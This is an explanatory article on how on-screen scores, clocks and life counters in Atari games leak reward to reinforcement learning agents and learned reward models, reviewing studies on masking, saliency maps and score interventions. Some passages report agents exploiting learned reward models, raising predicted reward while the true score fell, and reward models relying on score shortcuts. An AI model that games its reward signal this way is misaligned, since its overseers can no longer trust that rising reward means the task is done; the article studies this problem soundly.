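# Score Displays, Timers and Episode Endings as Reward Signals in an Agent's Observations

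## What an agent observes and how reward can show in it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives an observation of how the environment now looks and a number called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Video games became a standard test for such agents in the 2010s, partly because a game's points can serve as the reward.

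Game screens are designed for human players, so they also show a score, the number of remaining lives and sometimes a clock. An agent that learns from the screen observes these too, and some of them are leaked reward signals. A leaked reward signal is anything the agent receives, other than the reward itself, that lets it determine the amount or timing of reward without solving the task. A counter that badly disrupts one agent's learning can be harmless to another, and some counters show information that a good player needs.

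### A game of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks. Researchers run Breakout and many other Atari 2600 games through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that sends actions to an emulated console and returns images and rewards. According to the documentation from the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the software, the player has five lives and earns points for each broken brick depending on its colour. The score appears at the top left of the screen, with the lives next to it.

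The *state* is everything about the environment needed to predict what happens next. In Breakout, it includes the ball's position and direction, the paddle's position, the remaining bricks and the number of lives left. Such a state has the *Markov property*, meaning that the next state and reward can be predicted from it without knowing the past. The *observation* is what the agent receives, and it may contain less than the state. A still image of Breakout shows the ball's position but not its direction, so a rising ball and a falling one can produce the same image. This is called *state aliasing*. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari games from screen images, and pointed out that many emulator states are aliased in this way.

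The agent wants more than the next reward. It aims at the *return*, the sum of future rewards, usually discounted:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. A *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect from a state. DQN's estimates the return for each possible action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent learns these estimates by *bootstrapping*. After each step, it moves the old estimate towards the reward it just received plus γ times its own estimate for the next state.

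An episode can end by termination or truncation, and a learner that bootstraps must treat them differently. *Termination* is part of the task, as when the player loses the fifth life in Breakout. Nothing follows, so the learning target is the last reward alone. *Truncation* is imposed from outside the task, usually by a time limit. The game would have continued, so the learner should still add the estimated value of the next state. Breakout needs a time limit because it does not serve the ball until the player presses the fire button, and the Farama Foundation warns that an agent that never presses it gets no reward and never reaches the end of the episode. In the current software, each call to the step function returns an observation, a reward, separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags, and extra information that includes the number of lives.

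### The score is a running sum of reward

Mnih and colleagues defined the reward as the change in game score, and the Atari work that followed kept the definition. It has an awkward consequence. If Dₜ is the number on the screen at step t, and the game updates its display promptly, then

rₜ = Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ

so the screen shows the sum of all past rewards, and two consecutive screens show the latest one exactly. Nobody has to read the digits to profit from this. It is enough to notice that they changed. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, contains a hand-written reward function for the game Skiing that works just so: it looks up one number in the console's memory, compares it with the previous value, and pays 100 whenever the two differ. The function contains nothing about skis, slopes or gates, and yet it rewards the player for passing gates.

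The displayed score can contain more information than the training reward. Because scores differ so much between games, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during training, and they noted that the agent then cannot tell a large reward from a small one. When an agent breaks a valuable brick in Breakout, it gets a reward of 1, but the score on its screen rises by the brick's full value.

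### From the screen to the network

Whether these signals reach the learner depends on how the software prepares the images. The raw Atari frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in colour. The usual preprocessing converts it to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four images so that the network can detect motion. The agent typically acts only on every fourth frame, so a stack covers about a quarter of a second of play.

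In 2013 Mnih and colleagues reduced the 210 by 160 frame to 84 by 84 by shrinking it to 110 by 84 and then cropping it to a square that "roughly captures the playing area". The crop discarded 26 of the 110 rows, equal to about 50 rows of the original frame. They did not say which rows they removed, or mention the score. Since Breakout shows its score above the playing area, the crop probably removed the score there and in other games with the same layout. If so, the removal was accidental, since the only reason they gave for cropping was that their graphics-card code expected square inputs.

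The version of DQN that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 kept the score in the image. The scaling module in *DQN 3.0*, the code released to reproduce those results, converts the image to brightness values and resizes all of it without cropping. The standard tool today, the Farama Foundation's preprocessing code, also keeps the whole frame, which it resizes to 84 by 84 by default.

Cropping and plain resizing can both produce an 84 by 84 frame, so the phrase "84 by 84 greyscale" in an older paper does not establish whether the agent could see the score. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) wrote in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* that their conversion to 84 by 84 removes the score in most games, which fits a crop but not a plain resize.

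Shrinking the image to 40% of its original height blurs the digits. A digit ten pixels tall keeps four rows, which a person would struggle to read. A network that only has to detect a change from one image to the next has an easier task, and the four-image stack gives it both images at once. Stacking was meant to show which way the ball is moving, but it also shows recent changes in the score.

Some agents read the console's memory instead of the image. The Farama Foundation also offers the 128 bytes of this memory as an observation, and the game stores its counters there. Painting over part of the image doesn't hide the counters from these agents.

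### How much, how far, and when it ends

A signal on the screen can carry three kinds of information about reward, and each kind needs a different remedy.

A score display shows the amount of reward. A clock shows how far the episode has run, and a score that only rises also shows this, though more roughly. A life counter shows when the episode is close to ending, because with one life left the next mistake stops the game. Breakout doesn't deduct points for a lost ball, so its life counter gives information about future reward that the score lacks.

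A single display often carries more than one kind of information. *OCAtari* (2023), a tool that extracts objects from Atari screens, lists what each game displays, including score and lives in most games, a clock in Private Eye, a fuel meter in River Raid and an oxygen bar in Seaquest. The oxygen bar gives no reward and does not measure progress, since the player can refill it by surfacing, but it shows when the player is close to dying. In Skiing the clock shows nearly the whole reward because, as *HackAtari* explains, the score comes from the time taken plus penalties for missed gates. Hiding scores but leaving clocks visible would therefore still reveal most of the reward in that game.

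Signals can also come from outside the image. The learning program receives a termination flag, and some set-ups raise it whenever a life is lost. Bootstrapping then treats one Breakout game as five short episodes. The Farama Foundation leaves this option off in its code and notes that Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) advise against it.

Recent tests of language models on Atari also report rewards in text. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, play 20 games from full-resolution frames. After each action that changed the score, the software added a sentence saying that the model had received a positive or negative score, and it added another whenever the model lost a life. These notices gave the sign and timing of the reward but not its size. The prompt also included the last three clips with a nonzero reward,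 so a clip's inclusion was itself a sign of reward.

The notices can help or mislead an agent. In Breakout, the message about a lost life helped Gemini 2.5 Flash to serve the next ball, and its score improved significantly. In the shooting game Assault, GPT-5.4 Mini took an old notice of a positive score as evidence that its recent upward shots were hitting, and kept firing upward regardless of what the current frames showed. Fu and colleagues used another model to classify failures, and it attributed 22.4% of those in the two weaker settings to overreliance on text history, against 4.9% in the two stronger ones. These shares cover all old text, not only reward notices, and depend on a model's judgement, so they are better for comparing players than for measuring how much harm the notices do.

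### Learning from reward and learning the reward

The score display plays a different role for an agent that receives the true reward than for a network that must infer it.

DQN is an agent of the first sort. During training it gets rₜ from the emulator at every step, so the score on the screen gives it no new information about reward. The score can still show how far the game has progressed. A Breakout score of 300 means that most of the wall is gone, and in a game that unfolds the same way every time, a given score may coincide with a particular moment, so the agent can learn to take a certain action when that score appears. Such cues stop helping once the game changes. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a Sonic the Hedgehog agent relying on one of them, the on-screen timer. The agent's reward is correct throughout, and at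 worst it has learned to play by the wrong cues.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict reward from observations, demonstrations or human comparisons, such as people's choices between pairs of short clips. An agent then trains on the model's predictions in place of a true reward. The method is meant for tasks that nobody can score automatically. Atari games are a convenient place to test it because the experimenter knows the true score and can check the model against it. If the score also appears in the model's input, the test is no longer valid, because the model can predict reward by reading the score.

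*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an early statement of the problem, that the display "in theory could be used to trivially infer the reward". The experimenters therefore covered the score with black in all seven of their Atari games, which is known as *masking*. They also covered the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. Neither is a score, but both were probably close enough to the reward to stand in for it, since the ship count drops when the player shoots a ship and earns points, and speed in a race goes with overtaking. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) kept the black patch and also withheld from the agent the signals for lost lives and finished episodes.

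The reward model in the 2017 work took the same stack of four images as the agent, so it could compare one score with the next. The latest visible change in score comes from an earlier action rather than the current one. This delay hardly matters because the training method compares total predicted reward over whole clips, and a total barely changes if every point arrives one step late.

A reward model that relies on the scoreboard makes correct predictions in the original game, since points appear there only when the player earns them. An agent trained on those predictions may play well, which could be enough for someone who only wants a good Breakout player. But the model has learned nothing about bricks or balls, so its success is no evidence that the method would work on tasks without a scoreboard, which are the tasks the method was built for. Its predictions also depend on a patch of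 screen that another version of the game may lack. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a reward model for Seaquest that relied on the score display.

### When a counter belongs to the state

It would be simple if every counter could go under a black patch. Some cannot, because the rules of the game depend on them.

Pong is the plainest case. Weitkamp and colleagues describe it as a game won by the first player to reach 21. *R3L* (2024) notes that final scores, counted as the agent's points minus the opponent's, run from −21 to 21. If an agent wins each rally with probability 0.9 and we ignore discounting, it can expect to finish about 18.7 points ahead from 0–0. At 20–20 one rally remains, so the expected return is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The ball and paddles may be in identical positions in the two cases. Without the score, the agent cannot tell them apart and has to use the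 same estimate for both. The picture without the score therefore lacks the Markov property, and stacking four images does not restore it, because the points that matter were scored minutes ago.

Discounting narrows the gap but does not close it. If rallies end 50 steps apart and γ is 0.99, each later point counts for about 0.6 of the one before it, and the two values become roughly 2.0 and 0.8 when the next point is about to be scored. The best play in Pong is to win the rally, whatever the score, so an agent that can't see the score may misjudge its prospects and still play well. In a game where a trailing player should take risks, such an agent would also choose bad moves.

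Until the player clears the first wall in Breakout, the score equals the combined worth of the missing bricks, which are visible, so covering the score removes almost nothing that the agent could not recover. The life counter is harder to recover because the same wall and ball can appear with five lives or with one, and the expected return differs a good deal. A usable test is to cover the counter and check whether the rest of the observation still predicts the next rewards and the ending equally well. If it does not, the counter is part of the state, however much it also reveals about reward.

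In Pong, a reward model does not need the score, because the ball visibly passes a paddle when a point is earned, but a value function needs it to know how much of the match is left. If an experimenter trains both on the same images, keeping the score handicaps the reward model and removing it handicaps the value function. Giving them different images avoids this. Time limits raise the same question about the clock, because an agent that cannot observe how many steps remain faces states that look alike but are worth different amounts.

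## Learned reward functions that read the score

Researchers usually judge a reward model by training an agent on its predictions and watching how well the agent plays. This test is indirect, because a bad result may come from the reward model or from the agent's training, and a good result is possible even if the reward model has learned something other than the task. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), by Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, tests directly whether a reward model uses the score on the screen.

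### Blurring parts of the screen

The experiment made the learning problem much easier than it is in practice. Reward models normally learn from human judgements, which are few and sometimes wrong. Here an expert agent played the game, and the emulator supplied the true reward for every step: 1 if the player had scored, 0 if not. A convolutional network, the usual kind of network for images, learned to predict this reward from the stack of four images observed after the agent's action. The paper's notation for this function is R(s′), where s′ is the observation after the step.

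To find out which parts of the image the predictions depended on, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. Repeating this over the whole screen gives a saliency map. The blur hides an object's exact position and, across a stack of images, whether anything has changed.

In Breakout, the network's predictions depended most on the ball. This is sensible, because a reward is likely when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them, and there is none on steps when it is far away. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. The score display was the region that most consistently changed the network's predictions, although the network could have learned what a hit looks like.

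### Why Seaquest and not Breakout

Both games show a score, so the difference needs explaining, and Michaud and colleagues traced it to timing. Seaquest changes the number on the screen in the same step in which the emulator pays the reward. Breakout changes it one step later. Suppose that a player has 40 points and earns 20 more at step 10. The network's four images would then show these scores:

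| Images end at step | Correct prediction | Scores shown in Seaquest | Scores shown in Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| 10 | 1 | 40, 40, 40, 60 | 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| 11 | 0 | 40, 40, 60, 60 | 40, 40, 40, 60 |
| 12 | 0 | 40, 60, 60, 60 | 40, 40, 60, 60 |

In Seaquest, the score shown in the network's last two images differs only at step 10. The network can therefore be right every time by comparing the score area in those images and predicting 1 if they differ, without reading a digit. The size of the gain doesn't matter, because the correct prediction is 1 however many points the player earned.

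The same shortcut fails in Breakout. The player scores at step 10, but all four images still show 40, just as they did at step 9. By the time the number changes, at step 11, the correct prediction has gone back to 0. The network has to use something else in the images to identify step 10, and the ball reaching the wall serves that purpose. The Breakout model behaves sensibly because the game happens to update its score display late, not because of anything in the training method.

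### Removing the score

Michaud and colleagues then ran the same two reward models on versions of the games with no score on the screen. The Breakout model still predicted 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest model's predictions became far noisier.

This confirms that the Seaquest model needed the display, but it does not quite show that a change of digits was enough by itself. Testing that would mean changing the digits while nothing else happened in the game and checking whether the model predicted a reward, and the paper reports no such test for Atari. The noise is also a little odd, because if changing digits were the model's only cue, its output should settle at a constant value once the digits are gone. Perhaps the model also relied partly on the fish and torpedoes, or perhaps the empty patch disrupted its predictions because the training frames contained none.

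The paper recommends removing the score display from Atari games when testing reward learning methods, and its experiment supports that advice well. Whether an agent trained on a reward model that reads the score plays worse is a separate question.

### What the agents scored

Michaud and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Some agents received the true reward and others the reward model's predictions, and each kind was trained both with and without the score on the screen. The reward models had all learned with the score visible. The table gives the agents' returns, measured in true reward, and the ratio between the returns of the two kinds of agent. The returns date from 2020 and do not measure how well current agents play.

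| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 0.39 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 0.41 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 0.58 |

Removing the score display in Seaquest reduced the true-reward agent's return by 47% and the learned-reward agent's by 24%, so the ratio of learned-reward to true-reward return rose. If losing the display had ruined the reward model, the learned-reward agent's return should have fallen much more than the true-reward agent's.

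Breakout works as a control because its reward model predicted equally well with and without the display. Its learned-reward agent still lost 37% when the score disappeared, more than its counterpart in Seaquest. The true-reward agents also did worse without the score in both games, although they didn't need to infer their reward from the screen. Something other than the reward model must therefore have caused much of these losses. The agents may have used the score to choose actions, or the runs may have differed by chance.

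The paper doesn't give enough information to decide between these, because it reports one number for each condition, with no spread or count of runs. A single number is especially unreliable for Breakout. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz and colleagues found that the game's results were especially noisy, since the score depends heavily on whether the agent happens to discover that it can send the ball behind the wall. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model used the score display, but not that this harmed the agent's performance.

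One likely reason the learned-reward agents did so badly with the display in place is that the reward model was trained only on expert play, while an agent at the start of training gets into situations that an expert avoids. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* had already reported a problem of this kind. When the reward model was trained only on clips from the beginning of training, it captured only part of the true reward, and in Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to win them. But this explanation fits Breakout better than Seaquest. A model that detected changes in the score would be as accurate for a beginner as for an expert, and the Seaquest agent still reached only 41% of the true-reward agent's return. Either the Seaquest model read the score less exactly than the saliency map suggests, or the gap comes from chance.

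### A wrong rule that trains a good agent

A smaller experiment in the same paper helps explain how predictions can go wrong without the agent playing badly. The agent has to reach a goal block placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner of an 11 by 11 grid. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. This time the reward model received the images from before and after each move.

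To compute the reward correctly, a program has to note where the goal was before the move and check whether the agent is there afterwards. The saliency map showed that the model's output depended almost entirely on the image after the move, so the model could not be doing this. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a simpler rule, which was to predict 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. This rule is always right in the original grid, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it.

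They tested the guess on hand-made images. When they deleted the goal, the model predicted about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of them, it predicted about 0 instead of the correct 1. With many goals in the image, it predicted a large negative number.

Then they trained agents in a grid with a goal in both corners, where the rule gives the wrong answer every time the agent succeeds. The agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. When an agent reached one goal, the other was still visible, so the model predicted roughly 0. Everywhere else it predicted slightly less than 0, so reaching a goal still had the highest predicted reward.

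The same reasoning applies to the Seaquest model. An agent's behaviour depends on which outcomes bring more reward, so a model can get every reward value wrong and still rank the outcomes correctly. A small error can also do great damage if it reverses the order of the two best options. Michaud and colleagues explain that their grid model would fail if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would learn to go to that object. A score-reading model has a corresponding weakness wherever the digits can change without the player doing anything useful. This rarely happens in an ordinary Atari game, which may partly explain why the damage did not show in the returns.

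### Preferences between clips

Christiano's team had covered the score in 2017, and Ibarz's team did so a year later, in both cases as a precaution. Neither paper reports a run with the score left visible, so neither measures how much a visible score would have changed the results. The training method makes the precaution sensible, though. It works on pairs of short clips, and the model's predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

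P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. Only these totals count, and each clip lasts 25 steps, so the one-step delay that kept the score out of Michaud's Breakout model would give almost no protection here.

Covering the score alone may not hide the reward. Christiano's team also covered the speedometer in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues explain that Enduro awards points continuously, at a rate proportional to the car's speed. The speedometer is therefore close to a direct reading of the current reward.

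Christiano's team also told the contractors who compared the clips to judge only what happens in the clip itself, and to ignore whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level. Without this rule, the contractors might have preferred clips from games that had gone well earlier. The reward model would then have learned to value a good position, whether or not the agent was acting well at that moment.

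Ibarz's team added recordings of a human expert, which created a new risk if the score was visible. In some of their experiments, the software paired clips from an agent at the start of training with clips from the expert and automatically labelled the expert's clips as better. In Seaquest, the expert's games ended with scores between 56,510 and 101,120, while even the finished agent averaged about 500. With the score on the screen, a reward model could have got most of these labels right by favouring the score with more digits.

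The black patch that Ibarz and colleagues used to hide the score caused a problem of its own. The agent first imitated an expert's recorded games and then played for itself. At one point the patch sat in a slightly different position in the recordings than in the agent's own games, so it marked which images came from the expert. This small mismatch cut the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. The researchers tried to make the agent less sensitive to such differences by adding noise and penalising complex solutions, but this hurt performance significantly.

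Covering the score also did not make the reward models reliable. When Ibarz's team froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found behaviour that the model rewarded and the game did not, so the predicted reward rose while the true score fell. A model that read the score would probably have been harder to exploit, since the digits in these games go up only when the player earns points. Covering the score can therefore make a method look worse in an Atari test.

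### Learning from demonstrations alone

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward from demonstrations, without asking anyone to compare clips. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, used an adversarial version. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's play from the agent's, and its output is used to compute the reward. The agent trains on that reward, which makes its play more like the expert's, and then the discriminator trains again.

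Their paper does not mention covering the score. For Pong, it lists each player's score, along with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, as what a compact description of the game should include. Including the score is right for a value function but risky for a discriminator. In Enduro, their expert scored more than 400 points and a random player scored none. If the digits were visible, the discriminator could have separated the two by the size of the number without learning anything about driving. The resulting reward would be high on any screen with a large score and would not help the agent learn how to reach one.

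Tucker and colleagues did not test for this. Their agents learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but they kept hitting other cars and finished far below the expert. The researchers blamed unstable training and a discriminator that memorised the expert recordings. Their agents did reach nearly expert level in Catcher, a much simpler game in which a paddle catches falling blocks.

### Ranked demonstrations

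Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, dealt with the display more thoroughly than earlier work. Their method, T-REX, starts from a set of demonstrations that someone has ranked. The main Atari experiments used 12, all recorded from partly trained agents. The reward model learns to give better demonstrations a higher total, using the same formula as the preference methods. The aim is to learn what makes one demonstration better than another, so that an agent trained on the model can outplay all of them.

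T-REX learns from ranked demonstrations, and better demonstrations reach higher scores, so its network can use the number itself. In Michaud's experiment, the useful signal was instead a change from one image to the next. Brown's team covered the score and the remaining lives in every game because they feared that the network would "only look at the score and recognize, say, the number of significant digits". Shrinking the image would not have prevented this, since a four-digit number is still wider than a two-digit one when the digits are too blurred to read.

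The way Brown and colleagues picked training examples increased the risk. Most training pairs were short segments of equal length, one from a worse demonstration and one from a better one, and the segment from the better demonstration never started earlier than the other. They found that this worked better than choosing segments freely, partly because it avoided comparing the late part of a bad game with the early part of a good one. But it also means that any number that only goes up during a game, including a plain clock, will almost always be higher in the preferred segment, so a network could rank nearly every pair correctly using that number alone.

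They therefore also covered the sector number and the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider, the number of rescued divers and the oxygen meter in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero. In Enduro they covered the lower half of the dashboard to hide the car's position in the race. They describe using these masks to learn and predict rewards, so the agent itself may still have seen the full screen. Christiano's and Ibarz's teams had given the agent and the reward model the same covered images.

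Without the displays, and with the true ranking of the demonstrations, T-REX agents beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. They averaged 221 points in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 747 in Seaquest, where it scored 600. Each T-REX average comes from the best of three training runs, so it somewhat overstates the method's typical performance. Still, a reward model can clearly learn something useful about these games without seeing the score.

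It is less clear what the model learned. Brown and colleagues made saliency maps by covering small squares of the image with the background colour. In Breakout, the predictions depended mostly on the remaining bricks, with some weight on the ball and paddle. The image with the highest predicted reward had many bricks missing, and the one with the lowest had the whole wall intact. The score on the first wall is the total point value of the missing bricks, so the wall gave the model the same information that the mask had hidden in the score display. Few people would object to this, because breaking bricks is the point of the game. The model's predictions tracked how far the game had progressed, whereas those of Michaud's Breakout model tracked whether the player had just scored.

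In Pong, the best demonstration lost by 6 points, and the reward model ended up assigning higher reward to long games in which neither side won by much. Masking the on-screen counters could not have prevented this, because the model could learn that preference without them.

The Enduro mask hid the car's position but left the odometer visible. Saliency maps show that the predicted reward depended partly on the odometer, along with the player's car, the other cars and the edges of the road. The odometer adds up speed, so if Enduro gives points in proportion to speed, as Ibarz's team reported, the change in the odometer from one image to the next shows the reward almost as well as the score would.

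The T-REX agent averaged 587 points in Enduro, seven times the best demonstration's score, and some of that may be due to the odometer. But the odometer was not enough on its own. When paid workers ranked the same demonstrations from videos, they chose the better one in only 59% of the Enduro pairs, and the agent trained on their rankings scored almost nothing. An on-screen counter helps a reward model only if the training labels are consistent with it. Brown's team did not repeat the experiment with the odometer covered, so how much it contributed to the good result is unknown.

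## Score and life counters in the input of game-playing agents

An agent trained on the true reward does not need to read that reward from the screen, but changing the displayed score can still change how the agent plays.

An agent can use the score to track its position in a memorised route, or to tell which phase of the game it is in, for example when the second level looks identical to the first. Other counters are part of the game state that a good player needs to know. An experimenter therefore has to find out whether the agent's choices depend on the counter, and then whether a good player's choices would.

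### Estimating value and choosing actions

A counter can affect an agent's estimate of its prospects without affecting its moves. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of DQN that keeps the two apart. One part of the network, the value stream, estimates V(s), the value of the state s. Another part, the advantage stream, estimates A(s, a), which is how much better or worse action a is than the alternatives. The network combines them as

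Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (the average of A over all actions)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return for taking action a. V(s) is the same for every action, so a display that affects only V(s) cannot change which action has the highest Q.

Wang's team drew saliency maps for an agent trained on the racing game Enduro by calculating how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the outputs of the network's value and advantage streams. The value stream's output depended on the score and the road, particularly the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream's output hardly depended on the image until a car was directly ahead. This is consistent with the network using the score only to estimate future reward. But the maps show just two moments of play, and the researchers did not test the effect of altering the score.

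An Enduro agent has good reason to use the dashboard, which counts down the cars the player must still overtake that day. Yang and colleagues (2018), quoted in the survey of saliency research in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), observed that the reward stops when the player reaches the target and resumes the next day. Their agent learned to do nothing in the meantime. The same stretch of road therefore calls for different actions before and after the player reaches the target, and the dashboard shows which case applies. The pause in reward is also an exception to the account by Ibarz's team, who describe Enduro's points as arriving continuously.

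### The second wall in Breakout

In Breakout, the score can distinguish two otherwise identical screens. A single player can earn at most 896 points by clearing two identical walls worth 448 points each. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) noted in *Graying the black box* that the best agents of the time scored only about 450. They suspected that the agents had overfitted to the score, and so had learned to play a full wall when the score was 0 but not when it was 448. Their saliency maps for several games showed that DQN's value estimates depended on the score pixels. They suggested training an agent without those pixels but did not report doing so.

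Their own analysis contains another possible explanation. When few bricks remained, the ball often settled into a repeating path that hit no bricks, and the agent stayed in such positions for a long time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a DQN agent that could stop playing at this stage. After it lost a ball, its paddle sat half hidden at the right edge of the screen. It kept choosing to move right because nothing on the screen changed, and only a random action could restart the game. They attributed this to too little training on nearly empty walls. An agent that rarely finishes the first wall also gets little practice on the second, so it could stay near 450 points whether or not it used the score.

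The score is technically part of the state in Breakout, because a full wall at 448 points is the last one and a full wall at 0 is not. This makes almost no difference to a discounted return. If clearing a wall takes 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, the first point from the next wall is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a point now. The best way to play is also the same on both walls. An agent therefore gains little from seeing the score, and if Zahavy's team was right, seeing it could hurt performance.

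### Four false scores in Amidar

A saliency map can suggest that an agent uses the score, and researchers can test this by changing the score. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers rarely tested claims based on saliency maps. They collected 46 such claims about agents from 90 papers. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with a more direct experiment. The claim about Breakout's score pixels was among those left untested.

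Atrey's team ran their own test on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player must walk along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. They trained an advantage actor-critic (A2C) agent, in which a single network both chose the actions and estimated the value of the state, for 40 million iterations. In its saliency maps, the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The team suggested that the agent might have associated a rising score with reward or, because Amidar is deterministic, might have built a lookup table from scores to actions.

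To test this, they used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets experimenters set individual variables. They changed the score in four ways and let the agent keep playing. The table lists the four changes, with correlations explained below.

| Intervention | What the screen showed | Correlation, object saliency | p-value | Correlation, perturbation saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
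| Intermittent reset | Back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −0.10 |
| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.02 |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Decreasing | 3,000 at first, then 1 to 20 lower at each step | 0.119 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | −0.09 |

The results are averages over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps. If the agent died early, its last reward was carried forward and the saliency was set to zero for the remaining steps.

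All four interventions changed the course of the agent's total reward, typically because the agent died early. This cause matters because Atari experiments usually compute reward from the score, so an edit that also affected the reward calculation would have lowered the total even if the agent had played as before.

The paper shows the size of each loss only as a curve, without numerical values, and describes the losses in two ways. One sentence states that the reward differed under every intervention, while another singles out the "non-ordered" scores as degrading performance. Both statements can be true if every false score changed the outcome, but the resets and random numbers clearly reduced performance and the fixed and decreasing scores had a much smaller effect.

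If that is right, the agent was not simply using the score to look up its next move. With a fixed score, it would have looked up the same move all game, and with a score starting at 3,000, it would have looked up the wrong moves, so both changes should have ruined the route. It is hard to say why the jumping numbers were worse. Falling scores might have confused the network because they never occur in normal play, but the decreasing score fell at every step and seems to have done less harm.

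The experiment shows that the agent's actions depended on the score, because only the score changed and the agent died sooner. This dependence is a shortcut, since the board shows which passages remain and an Amidar player does not need the score to decide where to walk. The experiment does not show that an agent trained without the score would have played better. It also seems to have used a single trained agent, a choice Atrey's team call arbitrary because their subject was the method of explanation.

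The saliency of the score, averaged over a box of 25 by 15 pixels around the number, changed little from the normal game under all four interventions. The correlations in the table compare, step by step, how far the reward and the saliency each moved away from the normal game. For object saliency, which paints over one object at a time and records the effect on the output, they range from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the highest accounts for under 8% of the variation. Of the two other kinds of map, one had slightly negative correlations and the other had correlations between 0.26 and 0.29.

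In the paper's text, the p-values are insignificant for all interventions except one, but in the appendix table for object saliency, only the fixed score is insignificant. Neither version means much, because the p-values are consistent with treating 1,000 successive steps of play as independent measurements. Some of the correlation may also come from the rule for early deaths, which sets saliency to zero in runs whose reward has stopped growing.

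### What saliency maps can show

The Amidar maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, but they did not show how the network used it, since they looked nearly the same whether the agent played normally or died early.

Saliency maps can be very good at locating a cue. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels encoded the move that a strong agent would make, and the researchers trained new agents to copy that agent. Control agents saw random values in the same place, so they had to learn from the game itself. All the agents reached human level or better, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested.

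They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 48.4% picked the agent that used the hints and 35.5% picked the control. After seeing the same videos with saliency maps, 25.8% picked the agent that used the hints and 58.1% picked the control. But the test favoured the maps, because the hint revealed the entire answer and the students could compare the agent with a control. A score in an ordinary game is a weaker cue, and there is usually no comparable agent that never saw it.

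Saliency maps are less reliable when an agent uses a relevant object for the wrong purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Trained agents estimate the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, and their performance drops if the experimenter hides the opponent or makes it stand still. Saliency maps don't reveal this because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sound play.

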